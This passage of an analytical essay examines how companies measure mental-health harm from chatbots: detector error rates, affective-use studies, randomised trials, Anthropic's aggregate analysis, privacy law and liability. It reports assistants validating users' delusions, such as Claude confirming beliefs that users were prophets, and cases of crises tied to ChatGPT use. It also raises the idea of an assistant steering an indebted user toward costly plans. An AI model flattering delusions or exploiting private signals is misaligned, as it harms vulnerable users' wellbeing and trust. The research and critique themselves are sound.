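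OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. In the example above, the detector flags 1.13% of users, and an analyst who knows its error rates can work back to the true 0.15%. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean only 0.04% of users were in crisis. The company acknowledges in a footnote that catching more unsafe conversations means accepting more false alarms, but it does not publish the false-alarm rate or the miss rate for its detectors.

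Outside clinicians reviewed OpenAI's definitions, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies to people in serious distress. They judged 39–52% fewer replies undesirable from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though any two experts agreed only 71–77% of the time. These ratings are useful evidence about how ChatGPT responds to distress, but they give little information about how often the detectors miss it. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was adjusting their thresholds.

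OpenAI's safety updates of February, April and May 2026 describe new safeguards but give no newer estimates of prevalence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the 0.15% figure for emotional attachment and describes the wider evidence on mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

### Studies of emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied *affective use*, in which people turn to a chatbot for emotional support or companionship. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated classifiers on more than three million conversations. Five tested for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and 20 for specific cues, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who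 had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The survey found smaller differences, with power users only slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend. Only a minority in each group did. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had initially been available only on phones.

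The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and found that the results correlated with survey answers. They recommend using the classifiers to describe patterns of use, not to judge individual conversations. Phang and colleagues point out that long conversations produce more false alarms when a classifier rates every message separately, and they ran an additional analysis to adjust for this. An error rate of 1% per message would wrongly flag about 39% of conversations with 50 messages.

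The project also included a randomised trial with 981 people, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of task, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who used ChatGPT most had worse outcomes on average. But they chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonelier or lonely people used it more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

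Newer trials address that question more directly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for two weeks with people who gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell significantly more in the two-week group (*p* = 0.028), and the difference in social behaviour grew during the trial. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The two findings are compatible, since giving up an established habit may have a different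 effect from starting a new one.

None of these trials could measure rare crises, since even 981 participants would probably include only one or two people in crisis in a given week.

### Anthropic's aggregate analysis

Anthropic uses a tool called *Clio* to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. AI models classify and summarise millions of conversations, and researchers see the totals and descriptions without reading the chats.

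In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study affective use in a sample of almost 4.5 million conversations. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), 2.9% of conversations counted as affective and 0.5% involved companionship or roleplay. People's language typically became more positive as these conversations went on, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns.

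A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), makes that sign less reassuring. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions. In some, Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or the victims of a conspiracy. A user who is told they are a prophet may sound delighted. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

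| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues consider the last two figures lower bounds, because a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Risk also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A monitoring team could therefore find more of these higher-risk conversations by sampling personal topics more heavily than a random sample would.

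Anthropic's researchers checked the classifiers against human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings by the main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test for rare harm, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter at such low rates. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe. An initial screening step also discarded roughly one in ten of the conversations that the study was looking for, which would make the estimate too low.

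### What each method can detect, and when

| Method | Harm it can detect | Harm it tends to miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading individual chats | A crisis that the user puts into words | Distress the user hides, and slow changes across many chats | Seconds for an alarm, an hour or more for a review |
| Aggregate analysis | Patterns and trends across many users | What happens to a person after the chat | Weeks |
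| Periodic surveys | Loneliness or dependence that people recognise | People who don't reply, and very rare harm | Months |
| Randomised trials | Average effects of common kinds of use | Rare crises, and harm slower than the trial | Months to years |

Only the first method can help a particular person in time. The others can show a company what to look for, and OpenAI's experience shows how badly users can be harmed when a company finds out late. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that, on a public Reddit forum, posts about emotional support from ChatGPT or attachment to it began to rise in May 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an early internal warning came in March 2025, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations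 and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. OpenAI based its estimates of psychosis and emotional attachment on a sample of conversations that it analysed after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 15 months after the Reddit posts began to rise.

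The Reddit study examined the data after the problem had become well known. Someone monitoring the forum in 2024 would have seen many other trends, most of them harmless. Still, reading public posts takes few resources and doesn't intrude on private chats, and a rise like this would have been a good reason to start a more careful study.

Follow-up surveys can find effects that take longer to appear, but they don't reach every participant. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) resurveyed participants from an earlier five-week trial, but could invite only those who had agreed to further contact. People in crisis may be especially unlikely to reply.

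Outsiders can also test an assistant by posing as users in distress. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found failures in five key areas. Such tests can reveal a dangerous response before a real teenager receives it, but they can't measure how often real teenagers receive one.

### Privacy and the duty to notice

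Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her conversations with ChatGPT may have been the only signal that could have led someone to help her.

She might not have written them if she had expected a stranger to read them. Suppose 20% of people in crisis stop confiding in an assistant once they learn that it monitors for distress. A detector that catches 90% of those who still confide would catch only 72% of everyone in crisis, and those who stopped confiding would also lose whatever comfort the conversations gave them. People might also hold back because their chats could be read for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents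 that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. A promise that only trained safety staff will see a flagged chat is less reassuring if other staff or contractors may see it for another purpose.

Detecting danger that builds up slowly requires keeping more data, because a request that looks harmless today may be alarming after what the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which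 could lead ChatGPT to treat a crime novelist as a threat. Even accurate notes are a privacy risk because they are highly sensitive health records. OpenAI reduces both risks by keeping the notes for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns.

European law allows some of this monitoring but restricts how companies do it. A company that infers that a user is at risk of suicide is probably processing health data, which the GDPR regulates more strictly than most personal data. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools generally prevents an assistant from inferring distress from a student's voice, but it still allows the assistant to look for distress in what the student types.

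Lawsuits create pressure to observe more. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. Other cases concern violence. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts* summarises reports that staff had urged OpenAI to alert police to violent conversations and that its leaders did not always do so. It also mentions a criminal investigation by Florida's attorney general linked to a university shooting. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged conversations, and the company notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

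The liability standard courts adopt will affect what companies observe. A company liable only for dangers it noticed has a reason to look less, while one liable for dangers it should have noticed has a reason to flag more people, and perhaps to call the police about someone who was only venting. A standard that covers the whole process would avoid both incentives. Courts would consider whether the company measured its detectors' error rates, chose a response suited to them and had enough reviewers to keep up. Understaffing may already be a problem, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

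### Signals that nobody chose

An assistant connected to someone's email and purchases receives many signals about their welfare that no designer chose to include. The user may have granted access so it could book a flight, but the same inbox could contain an overdue rent notice, a letter from a clinic and a month of unanswered messages to a friend. Order histories can reveal drinking or insomnia. These become policy inputs once the assistant can see them while deciding what to do, even if nobody has considered whether it should use them.

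These signals are more intrusive than a chat about loneliness, because the user has not chosen to raise the subject and the emails also contain private information about other people. They are also easy to misread. Someone who orders six bottles of wine may be planning a party, so an assistant that commented on every such order would be insulting and usually wrong.

A sensible default would be for the assistant to use such information only for the task the user requested, with a narrow exception for immediate danger. Designers would have to check that the assistant follows this rule. They could give it two invented inboxes that are identical except for a letter about debt, ask it to recommend a phone for each user, and see whether it steers the indebted user towards an expensive payment plan.
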